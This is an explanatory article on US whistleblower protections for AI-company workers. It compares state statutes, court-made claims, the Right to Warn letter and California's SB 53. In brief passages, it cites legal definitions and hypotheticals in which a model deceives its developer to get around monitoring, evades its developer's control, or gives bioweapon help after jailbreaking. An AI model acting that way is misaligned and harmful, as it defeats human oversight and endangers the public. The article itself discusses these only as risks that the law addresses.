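# State and federal whistleblower protection for AI workers in the United States, and which law applies to whom

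## What is whistleblower protection, and why do AI workers have so many partial versions of it?

Whistleblower protection is the part of employment law that forbids employers from punishing workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger. Such punishment is called retaliation, and it includes firing, demoting and threatening. A report that a particular law covers is called a protected disclosure. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, a worker who suffers retaliation can usually sue the employer or complain to a government agency, and can win money or get a lost job back. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) argues that such laws are needed because employees often see wrongdoing well before the public or the government does, and fear of retaliation can keep them quiet.

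No single United States law protects all whistleblowers at private companies. Someone at an AI company who wants to report a danger has to search through federal statutes, state statutes and court decisions, each of which covers only some people, some subjects and some kinds of report. This patchwork is older than the AI industry and comes from the way American law treats dismissal in general.

### Employment at will and its exceptions

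American employers can normally dismiss workers at any time without giving a reason. Under this rule, called employment at will, an employee without a written contract can lose their job for "good cause, bad cause, or no cause at all", as Muhl (2001) writes in *The employment-at-will doctrine*. The rule took hold in the second half of the nineteenth century, and courts defended it as even-handed because workers were also free to quit at whim. Most other countries allow dismissal only for cause, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). Montana is the only state that has abandoned the rule. Its 1987 law requires good cause for dismissal after a probationary period and caps damages at four years of lost wages.

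Whistleblower laws are exceptions to employment at will, so a fired engineer has to show that her employer acted for a forbidden reason, not just that the decision was unfair or foolish. The employer can answer with any lawful reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a recent dispute. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell from these facts whether the company retaliated.

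The exceptions come from judges, state legislatures and Congress.

Judges created the claim for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, beginning in California in 1959 with the case of Peter Petermann, a business agent for the Teamsters union. The union told him to lie to a state legislative committee investigating corruption. He told the truth, and the union fired him the next day. The appeal court ruled for him, reasoning that perjury was already a crime and that letting employers fire workers for refusing to commit it would encourage it. Other states slowly followed. Muhl's table lists 42 states and the District of Columbia as recognizing the claim in October 2000, and *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) counts 44 states.

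The states that accept this claim disagree about what public policy is. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court allowed a suit by Ray Palmateer, who alleged that International Harvester had fired him for telling the police about a co-worker's possible crimes. No Illinois statute dealt with such reports, but the court held that public policy favoured them anyway. Two years later Wisconsin's Supreme Court limited the exception to policies expressed in existing law, and held that "praiseworthy" conduct was not enough. New York's highest court refused to create an exception at all, holding that such a change was up to the legislature. The narrow readings are the greater risk for AI workers. Wilson and colleagues report that courts have required whistleblowers to identify a specific statutory violation, and there is little law on dangerous AI to cite.

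State legislatures have written their own whistleblower statutes. LawAI prefers these to court-made claims, because even a lawyer often cannot predict how a court will apply "public policy" to new facts. But the statutes differ from state to state, and some protect only public employees. A few states have recently added laws that apply only to AI companies.

Congress has legislated subject by subject. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, an agency of the Labor Department, enforces anti-retaliation provisions in more than 20 federal laws, according to OSHA's *Whistleblower Protection*. The subjects OSHA lists include airlines, food safety, nuclear power, pipelines, railroads, securities, tax and money laundering, but not AI. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* dates protections in nuclear energy to 1978, the federal civil service to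 1989, airlines to 2000 and Wall Street to 2010. In finance, Sayidali and colleagues trace the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act to the financial crisis of 2008.

Congress still works this way. On October 9, 2026, as a film about the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen opened in cinemas, Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky announced a bill to protect current and former workers at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (*Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). Until Congress passes a statute for their industry, AI workers have federal protection only when their concern involves a subject Congress has already covered, such as fraud on investors.

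### The parts of a whistleblower law

A whistleblower law has to specify whom it protects, what they may report and to whom, how sure they must be, and what they can do if their employer retaliates. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) collects the federal laws, which differ widely on these points. They include the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009, which governed that year's economic stimulus; a 2020 law on antitrust crimes; and the Asbestos Hazard Emergency Response Act, which deals with asbestos in schools.

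| | Stimulus law | Antitrust law | Asbestos law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees of non-federal employers that received stimulus money | Employees, contractors, subcontractors and agents | Any person, against retaliation by a state or local education agency |
| What | Violations of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, in connection with the money | Antitrust violations and connected crimes | Potential violations of the asbestos law |
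| To whom | Supervisors, inspectors general, Congress, regulators, police, courts | Supervisors or the federal government | Anyone |
| Belief | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | No standard in the text |
| Route to a remedy | Complaint to an inspector general | Complaint to the Secretary of Labor within 180 days; federal court if 180 more days pass without a decision | Complaint to the Secretary of Labor within 90 days |

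Any of these rows can decide an AI worker's case. Companies use contractors and outside testers as well as staff, and in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe whether to protect these outside workers as a central question. They expect wider coverage to improve accountability but cost companies more, since developers might have to build extra reporting channels. Protection can also depend on who receives the report. Wilson and colleagues distinguish reports to the employer, to a government body, and to the public, including the press. An engineer takes a large risk by calling a journalist if the relevant statute protects only reports to supervisors and officials.

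The belief a law requires determines whether a worker who turns out to be wrong is still protected. Under a "reasonable belief" standard, a worker with good reason to suspect a violation is protected even if none occurred, as Broad-Cavanagh explains in *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*. Illinois instead uses the phrase "good faith belief," which emphasizes the worker's honesty.

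Rules of proof can matter as much as the remedy, because an at-will employer can easily give another reason for a firing. Under the stimulus law, the worker first had to show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, and could do so with circumstantial evidence, such as a firing soon after the report. The employer then had to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

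### Reports of violations and reports of danger

For AI, the most important of the five points is what a worker may report. A violation-based law protects only reports of conduct that the worker believes breaks a law or regulation. A danger-based law also protects reports of serious danger to the public, even if no law has been broken.

LawAI describes a hypothetical company whose tests show that its model, with a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and one of the testers takes the results to the government. California's general whistleblower statute is violation-based, so it would protect the tester only if the release broke a law or regulation. Since LawAI wrote this, California has passed SB 53, a 2025 law for developers of the most powerful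 models, which covers some reports of this kind.

Such a release may not be lawful. Bullock and Arnold, discussing a similar case about cyberattacks, note that some American criminal laws are very broad, and that an enterprising prosecutor might win a conviction after a disaster. But the tester has to decide before any disaster, without knowing what legal argument a prosecutor would make. New technology adds to this uncertainty. The music-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999, and in 2005 the courts were still working out whether its successors were legal.

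A violation-based law covers more as legislatures regulate more, because each new duty on AI developers creates another violation that workers can report. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made this point to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024, saying that whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with other rules" (quoted in Broad-Cavanagh). On this view, the gap exists partly because there is so little AI law, though the prospect of future laws does little to help a worker who finds a hazard this year.

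Several laws already protect workers who report dangers. Federal employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and railroad workers when they report hazardous safety conditions. The stimulus law used the federal employees' wording, and Illinois applies much the same wording to employees in general. The serious objection is that such protection could be too broad. Bullock and Arnold accept that a loose law could let disgruntled staff give technical secrets to competitors, and they see the words "substantial and specific", together with a limit on who can receive reports, as the safeguard. They also accept that fears of highly speculative future harm will probably go unprotected. This could exclude some of the gravest warnings about AI, such as those about systems that escape human control.

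Danger-based laws also differ in how much danger they require. Gantt's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* considers an employee who reports that a chatbot fosters emotional attachment and contributes to psychotic episodes. He thinks this would count as a substantial and specific danger to public health, but would probably fall short of the "catastrophic risk" that SB 53 requires, for which the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

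### The Right to Warn letter

Current and former employees of AI companies brought this gap to public attention. On June 4, 2024, a few weeks after news broke that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign restrictive agreements, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven of the thirteen signers worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

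The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it with governments, so that current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower protections were no answer, they wrote, "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked the companies for four commitments:

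- to drop agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and not to punish such criticism by holding back vested pay;
- to set up an anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
- to support open criticism, with protection for trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

These were requests to companies, and the last one goes further than most whistleblower statutes, which rarely protect disclosure to the public. Legislators took up the complaint about the law in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 and Congress has not passed. Bullock and Arnold credit the controversy over OpenAI's exit paperwork with helping to produce the bill.

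Thirteen people are too few to represent the industry. Wilson and colleagues also quote from an anonymous survey of AI employees, whose full results were not yet available when they wrote. One respondent knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement with the company. One response is weak evidence of how common such beliefs are, but it shows that a worker can stay silent without ever learning what the law would have allowed.

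### Four meanings of an employer's "jurisdiction"

Because so much of the protection comes from the states, a worker also needs to know which state's law applies. People often put this as a question about the employer's jurisdiction, a word that can refer to four different places:

- the state where the employee does the work;
- the state where the company has its headquarters;
- the state where the company is incorporated, meaning the one that issued its corporate charter, which is often Delaware even for companies with no office there;
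- any state where the company does business, which for an online AI service may be all fifty.

Writers on AI whistleblowing switch, with little notice, between where a company has its headquarters and where a worker lives or works. LawAI calls California the most important state for the industry because most frontier developers have their headquarters there, but describes the state's general statute as protecting California workers. Gantt reads SB 53 as covering California-based employees. Broad-Cavanagh looks to the state in which whistleblowers "live or work", which can be two different states for someone who commutes across a state line.

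The differences matter most for remote staff. A safety researcher might work from her home in Atlanta for a company headquartered in San Francisco, incorporated in Delaware and serving customers in New York. If she reports a serious danger that breaks no law and the company fires her, her protection could depend on which state's law applies. Muhl listed Georgia among the few states whose courts recognised none of the main exceptions to employment at will. California's general statute would protect her only if she had reported a violation. New York now has a statute that covers serious and specific risks to public health or safety, and her report could qualify.

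## What do ordinary state whistleblower laws cover?

The researcher in Atlanta would have a good claim under some states' laws and none under others, because general whistleblower laws differ in what they let a worker report. New York and Illinois protect reports of serious danger as well as reports of violations. The California and Connecticut statutes cover only reports of violations, though Connecticut also has an unusual free-speech law that may cover some reports of danger. Washington and Texas have no general whistleblower statute for private-sector workers. Judges have made the rules there. In Texas, those rules protect people who refuse to commit crimes but not people who report them.

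| Law | Who | Does danger alone suffice? | Permitted recipients | Remedies | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California whistleblower statute | Employees, including some agency staff | No | Government agencies and police; people with authority over the worker; colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem | Damages, penalty of up to $10,000, legal fees | Three years for damages, under a general limit |
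| New York whistleblower statute | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Yes, on a reasonable belief | Supervisors; public bodies, usually after telling the employer | Job back or future pay, lost pay, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages | Two years |
| Illinois whistleblower statute | Employees and some contractors | Yes, on a good faith belief | Government agencies and police; supervisors, officers, board members | Job back, lost and future pay, up to $10,000 in liquidated damages, $10,000 penalty, legal fees | None stated; general limits apply |
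| Connecticut whistleblower statute | Employees | No | Connecticut and federal public bodies | Job back, lost pay and benefits; legal fees if the court allows | 90 days |
| Connecticut free-speech statute | Employees | Possibly | No list | Damages | None stated; general limits apply |
| Washington court-made claim | Dismissed employees | Rarely | No list | Lost earnings, emotional distress | Three years |
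| Texas court-made claim | Employees dismissed for refusing to commit a crime | No | Reports have no protection | Lost earnings, sometimes punitive damages | Two years |

### California

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that she is disclosing a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation, whatever its subject, according to the January 2025 text on the legal website FindLaw. Journalists are not among the permitted recipients of these disclosures.

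An employer also may not punish a worker because it suspects she has reported something or is about to, or because a relative of hers has. A business that gets its workers from a labor contractor can be liable as their "client employer", which could help people who label data for an AI company through a staffing agency. A report is protected even if reporting is part of the employee's job. This matters for safety testers, whose employers could otherwise argue that flagging a bad result is only ordinary work.

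California courts have read the statute broadly. In *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019), a state appeal court held that an employee does not have to name the law he thinks the employer is breaking. *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) involved a nightclub worker who complained to the owner about unpaid wages. The state Supreme Court held that a report is protected even when the person receiving it already knows of the violation.

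None of this helps if there is no violation. LawAI considers this the statute's most important gap, and gives the example of a tester whose company lawfully releases a model that helps with biological weapons. CSUDH's *whistleblower protection act*, a notice for university staff, also protects reports of unsafe working conditions, but only those that concern employees' own safety or health. A technician could use that to report a hazardous laboratory, but not to report the danger from the model, which mostly threatens people outside the company.

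The court-made claim for wrongful discharge does not fill the gap either. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector alleged that his employer had fired him for objecting to shipments of defective aircraft parts. The California Supreme Court let him sue because federal aviation safety regulations supplied the public policy that such a claim requires, but an AI tester has far fewer regulations to cite.

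However, a California worker who reports a dangerous model may also have a legal violation to report. If the company told customers or investors that the model was safe, that false statement can break consumer-protection or securities law. SB 53, the state's 2025 law for frontier developers, also created duties that a developer can violate. A careful whistleblower would therefore report the false statement or missed duty along with the danger. If the company has said nothing false and met its duties, she still falls into the gap in coverage.

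Where California's statute does apply, its rules of proof favour the worker. The leading case is *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, said his supervisor had told him to mistint slow-selling paint so the company would not have to buy it back from a retailer. He reported this to the company's ethics hotline. PPG later fired him, citing poor performance. A federal trial court rejected his claim. It applied a test from a 1973 U.S. Supreme Court decision that ultimately requires the employee to show that the employer's stated reason is a pretext.

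Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a law firm's guide to California employment law, explains that the California Supreme Court rejected this test and held that section 1102.6 of the Labor Code supplies the right one. Section 1102.6 has the same two steps as the 2009 stimulus law. The employee must show that her report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons.

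Lawson therefore did not have to prove that PPG's complaints about his performance were false. The rule would matter in a dispute like the one at OpenAI in January 2026, where the company cited misconduct. A worker who made a protected report can win even when the employer had a real complaint about her, unless the employer can show convincingly that it would have fired her for that complaint alone.

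An employee who wins can get damages and a penalty of up to $10,000. A 2020 amendment added legal fees, over objections that this would encourage workers to sue instead of settling. The statute has an exception for trade secret information, which could seriously limit its protection at a company that treats its test results as confidential.

### New York

New York's statute, Labor Law section 740, used to be much weaker. Its old text, reproduced in Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740*, covered health care fraud, and other violations of law only if they created "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". In a 1989 ruling, available on Leagle, a New York court held that a complaint about unlawful activity failed because it did not allege such a danger. The old text also required an actual violation, so an employee who reasonably but mistakenly believed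 the law had been broken could lose.

Amendments that took effect in January 2022 turned the two requirements into alternatives. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* now requires a worker to reasonably believe either that the employer is breaking a law or that its activity, policy or practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI's tester would have a plausible claim. Her employer would probably argue that the danger is not "specific" because nobody can say who will misuse the model or when. Her test results are the best answer. A colleague with a general fear about where AI is heading would have much less evidence.

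The statute covers former employees, and independent contractors who are natural persons and not employers themselves. A specialist whom an AI company pays directly to attack its models before release could qualify. But the statute forbids an employer to retaliate against its own workers, so if an AI company drops an outside testing firm after an unwelcome report, the firm's staff may have nobody to sue.

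New York also protects a worker who objects to a dangerous practice or refuses to take part in it. An engineer could decline to work on a release that she reasonably believes is a substantial and specific danger, even if the release is legal. California protects a refusal only if the activity would result in a violation of law.

The main trap in section 740 is the order in which a worker must report. Before going to a public body, she must make a good faith effort to tell a supervisor, and must give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. The statute lists five exceptions. She can go straight to the government if:

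- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety;
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment of the practice;
- the practice could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor;
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would result in physical harm to her or to someone else;
- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act.

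The last exception is probably the most useful for AI workers, because a safety team has often raised a problem internally before anyone considers contacting an official. The first exception is risky to rely on because it requires that an imminent danger exist and doesn't mention what the employee reasonably believes. A worker who skips her supervisor and turns out to be wrong about the urgency may therefore lose her protection.

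"Public body" includes Congress, any state legislature, courts, police, and federal, state or local agencies, so a worker can choose an official who understands the subject. Again, the term does not include the press.

Successful plaintiffs can get their jobs back, or future pay instead, along with lost wages, legal fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000. Punitive damages are available if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. The statute has no equivalent of California's two-step test. Employers have a defence if they acted for other reasons, but the statute doesn't specify how strong their evidence must be. A court can also order the worker to pay the employer's legal fees if the worker's case had no basis in law or fact.

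### The New York attorney general's appeal to AI workers

In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, issued a public alert urging workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices that could put New Yorkers at risk (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). Workers can use a secure portal and need not give their names. The alert named no company or investigation. Clark (2026), in *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out*, described the state as "actively soliciting" complaints about AI companies that may be skirting state law.

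New York's attorney general can already enforce the SHIELD Act, the state's data-security law, and bring civil cases over fraud, hacking and privacy breaches. From January 1, 2027, she can also enforce the RAISE Act, the state's law for large AI developers. In November she announced a unit called ASSET to handle this work along with digital scams and privacy threats, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). The unit will also enforce chatbot protections for children that take effect in June 2027.

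Section 740 still requires a worker to try the employer first, even when the attorney general has invited reports. Her office is a public body, so a report through the portal can qualify for protection, but a worker who uses it without telling a supervisor has no protection under the statute for that disclosure unless one of the five exceptions applies. Anonymity offers some practical safety because an employer can hardly punish someone it cannot identify, but in a small team the content of a report may reveal who wrote it. The press account of the alert mentions confidentiality and anonymity but not section 740 or its notice rule, which a worker would need to know about before using the portal.

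### Illinois, and the claim that only New York protects reports of danger

Illinois and New York both have general whistleblower statutes that protect private-sector workers who report dangers that break no law, though New York's is commonly said to be the only one. Since January 1, 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected an employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity either violates a state or federal law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The legislature amended the section twice in 2025, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited* still contains the danger wording.

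The claim was closer to the truth before 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867*, which made the change, marks the words it removed. These show that the old section covered only disclosures of violations, made to government agencies or in official proceedings, and did not mention supervisors. Even then New York was not alone, since Maine's general statute, for example, protects employees who report conditions or practices that put anyone's health or safety at risk.

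Two whistleblower lawyers, Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, make the same mistake in a broader form in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (January 2026). They say that general state laws may protect workers if they report conduct that violates other state laws. This is a fair summary of California law but leaves out what New York and Illinois added. An AI worker in Chicago who relied on it might stay silent when the law would have protected her.

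Illinois is the better state for LawAI's tester in several ways. She can go directly to a government or law enforcement agency without telling her employer first. She can also go to a supervisor, an officer or a board member, and the board may be the most useful when executives have already decided to release a model. Her belief must be in good faith, whereas the old text required "reasonable cause". The National Law Review expected this change to make claims easier to bring, but noted that Illinois courts had not yet defined "good faith". An honest but poorly supported fear might therefore be protected in Illinois but not in New York.

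The Act's defence clause is also narrower than New York's, because an Illinois employer has to show that it acted "solely" on grounds other than the protected report. Read literally, the clause gives no defence to an employer that fired someone partly for poor work and partly for her report. Workers who win can get reinstatement, back pay with 9% annual interest, future pay, legal fees, liquidated damages of up to $10,000 and a further civil penalty of $10,000. The state attorney general can also investigate and sue, which helps workers who cannot afford a lawsuit. A violation is also a misdemeanor.

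Illinois gives weaker protection to employees who refuse work. The Act protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity only if she believes in good faith that taking part would break a law or regulation. An engineer who declines to work on a dangerous but lawful release is therefore unprotected, although she would be protected if she reported it to the board. Contractors also face a harder test than in New York. The Act excludes a contractor who works free of the company's control, works outside its usual business or outside its premises, and has an independent trade. A freelance security researcher working from home could meet all three conditions.

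### Connecticut

Connecticut's whistleblower statute, section 31-51m, is the narrowest of the four. The January 2025 text on FindLaw protects employees who report violations or suspected violations of law to a public body. It does not protect an employee who tells only her manager. A 2014 Connecticut General Assembly bill would have added reports to supervisors and managers, but the 2025 text does not include them. "Public body" means a Connecticut or federal agency, so a report through the New York attorney general's portal would not seem to count.

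A report loses protection only if the employee knows it is false. She must first use any available administrative remedies, and then has only 90 days to sue, counted from the final decision or the violation, whichever is later. She can recover only her job, lost pay and benefits, and legal costs, which the court may award to whichever side wins.

A second Connecticut statute, section 31-51q, may do more for AI workers. According to Justia's *2019 Connecticut General Statutes* (2019), it makes employers liable for disciplining an employee who exercises free-speech rights under the federal or state constitution, as long as the speech does not substantially or materially interfere with her work or her relationship with the employer. Constitutional free-speech protections normally restrict only the government, but this statute extends them to employees of private companies.

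The leading decision on work-related speech is the Connecticut Supreme Court's *Richard Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors, LLC, et al* (2015). Trusz ran the unit that valued properties for UBS Realty's investment funds. In early 2008 he told management that some valuations were wrong and that the company had to disclose the errors to investors and return excess fees. A compliance officer and an outside auditor confirmed errors but concluded that the values did not have to be restated. Trusz kept objecting, and the company fired him that August. He alleged retaliation, which the company disputed.

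Trusz's job was valuing property, which created a problem for his claim. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect public employees from discipline for statements they make as part of their official duties. The Connecticut Supreme Court had already applied that limit to private workers' First Amendment claims, but in *Trusz* it refused to apply it to claims under the state constitution. Courts must instead balance the worker's interest in speaking against the employer's interest in running its business. The court confined this protection for job-related speech to a few serious subjects, including "threats to health and safety".

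That phrase does not require a violation of law. A safety tester in Connecticut who warned her managers that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would be speaking as part of her job about a threat to health and safety, so she could bring a claim that is unavailable under section 31-51m. CT Lawyer's *Emerging Questions for Connecticut's Employee Free Speech Statute* (2023) likewise treats such claims as viable after *Trusz*. She could reasonably sue on this basis if she were fired, but because the outcome depends on a balancing test and on whether her warnings disrupted the workplace, she cannot confidently judge in advance whether it is safe to speak.

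### Washington and Texas

In Washington, where Microsoft and Amazon are based, private-sector whistleblowers who are fired can sue for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, a claim created by the courts. The state's Supreme Court recognised it in *Thompson v. St. Regis Paper* (1984), in which a company controller said his employer had fired him for setting up accurate accounts to comply with a federal anti-bribery law. The claim mainly covers people fired for refusing to do something illegal, performing a public duty, exercising a legal right, or reporting their employer's misconduct.

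Reporting can therefore support a claim, but the worker must identify a clear public policy, usually in a constitution, a statute, a regulation or an earlier court decision. According to Broad-Cavanagh, such claims across the states generally require that the employer broke a law, though that law does not need its own whistleblower clause. Washington's rule is slightly broader. In *Dicomes v. State* (1989), its Supreme Court considered whether the employer had violated the letter or the policy of a law, so technically legal conduct might be enough if it defeats a law's purpose.

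One Washington case involved danger without any wrongdoing by the employer. Kevin Gardner drove an armoured truck for Loomis, which forbade drivers to leave their vehicles. He got out to help a woman being chased by a man with a knife, and Loomis fired him. In *Gardner v. Loomis Armored* (1996), the state Supreme Court ruled for him, citing a public policy of encouraging people to save lives. A safety tester would have only a weak argument that her warning served the same policy. The court framed the policy narrowly, around rescue from immediate, life-threatening danger, and she would be warning of possible future harm to people she cannot name.

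The claim also covers only dismissal. In *White v. State* (1997), the same court declined to extend it to an employee who complained of a retaliatory transfer. A Washington company that retaliates against a researcher for whistleblowing by moving them to a job without access to its models may therefore face no liability under this rule. New York's and Illinois's statutes also cover lesser punishments than dismissal.

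Texas protects much less. In *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), a deckhand said that his employer had fired him for refusing to pump a boat's bilges into the water, which the Coast Guard had told him was illegal. The Texas Supreme Court created an exception to employment at will for an employee dismissed "for the sole reason that the employee refused to perform an illegal act", and limited it to acts that carry criminal penalties.

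Texas's "sole reason" standard is harder to meet than California's, which requires a worker to show only that her report contributed to her dismissal. In Texas, she must show that nothing else contributed, so one genuine complaint about her attendance could defeat the claim.

The same court has repeatedly declined to protect employees who report wrongdoing. In *Winters v. Houston Chronicle Publishing* (1990), an employee who had told managers about suspected circulation fraud, theft and kickbacks lost because nobody had asked him to take part in them. In *Austin v. HealthTrust* (1998), the court refused to create a general claim for private-sector whistleblowers and left that to the legislature, which had passed protections for particular groups of workers.

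In Texas, whether an AI company's staff are protected depends on what the company asks them to do. Suppose managers tell an engineer to falsify test results that the company is sending to a federal agency, which can be a crime. If they fire her solely for refusing, she has a claim under *Sabine Pilot*. A colleague who discovers the falsified results and is fired for reporting them has no claim under *Sabine Pilot*, even though he has reported a crime. LawAI's tester would have an even weaker claim, because her company has broken no law and hasn't asked her to break one.

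## What do the state laws written for AI companies add?

California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York have each passed a law for companies that train the most powerful AI models. California's took effect on January 1, 2026, and Connecticut's whistleblower provisions on October 1, 2026. The Illinois and New York laws take effect on January 1, 2027. California, Connecticut and Illinois protect certain safety staff who report extreme dangers, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. California, Illinois and New York also impose safety duties on developers, and workers can report violations of those duties under the ordinary whistleblower laws. For most people at an AI company, these duties probably help more than the special protections for safety staff.

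All four laws define a frontier developer as a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a level that only very expensive models reach. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An engineer at a start-up that builds a chatbot on another company's model will usually have to rely on the general state laws.

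### California's SB 53

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" for making certain reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53's safety rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The enacted text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). California's general statute has no equivalent of the danger clause, so the tester in LawAI's example, whose company lawfully releases a model that helps with biological weapons, may now have a claim in California.

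A covered employee is someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The tester should qualify easily. A software engineer who comes across her results while repairing a database probably does not, even if he understands them as well as she does. The definition doesn't mention former employees, although seven of the thirteen signers of the Right to Warn letter had already left OpenAI.

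SB 53 leaves open whether "responsible" depends on a person's job description or on the work she actually does. Companies write the job descriptions, so the answer could decide a case.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of these things:

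- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident requirement excludes harm spread across separate incidents. If a chatbot contributed to sixty separate suicides over a year, they would not meet it. This is another obstacle for the employee in Gantt's example, who reports that a chatbot contributes to psychotic episodes. Child-safety concerns like those in the OpenAI dispute of January 2026 would usually fail to meet the requirement too.

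The definition also excludes risks from information that the public can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer could use this exclusion against the tester by pointing to textbooks and journal articles, so she would want results showing how much the model adds to what a determined person could find without it.

SB 53's safety duties concern frontier models, but its whistleblower provisions cover more models. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from any foundation model that a frontier developer makes or uses. A covered employee can therefore report a danger from one of her company's models even if it was trained with far less computing power than the frontier threshold.

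A covered employee in California can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Unlike a worker in New York, she doesn't have to tell her employer before going to the government. She can also call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, whose staff must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

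SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, so a worried employee might report there. But the office is not among the permitted recipients in the whistleblower chapter. The general statute should still protect her if she reports a violation of law, because the office is a government agency. She may have no protection if she reports a danger that breaks no law, although she would be protected if she reported the same danger to the attorney general.

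Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company must give an employee who makes a report monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share reports with its officers and directors, withholding each report from anyone accused in it. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that a danger or violation exists, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief, which is harder to show. An employee with an honest but poorly supported fear is therefore entitled to use the channel, but if the company identified her, it could argue that SB 53 did not forbid punishing her.

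Every frontier developer must tell its covered employees about their rights. It can post a notice in the workplace and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or it can send each covered employee a written notice every year and get an acknowledgment. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes this as a duty to all employees, but the statute requires notice only to covered ones. An individual notice could help an employee show that she is covered, since the company will find it awkward to deny this after sending her one.

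A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue and, if she wins, recover legal fees. The two-step test of proof is the same as in the general statute. She can also ask for a temporary court order before trial. The court must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from speaking up, and must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. An appeal does not suspend the order. Returning to work during the case could help a fired researcher more than damages several years later. The chapter sets no amount for damages, but its remedies add to those in other California laws.

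Starting January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual report on the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The annual reports should give the first official indication of how much workers use the law.

### How safety duties create violations to report

Most employees of a frontier developer are not "covered employees" under SB 53, but the law helps them indirectly. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a violation of state law, and SB 53 made illegal several things that had been matters of company policy.

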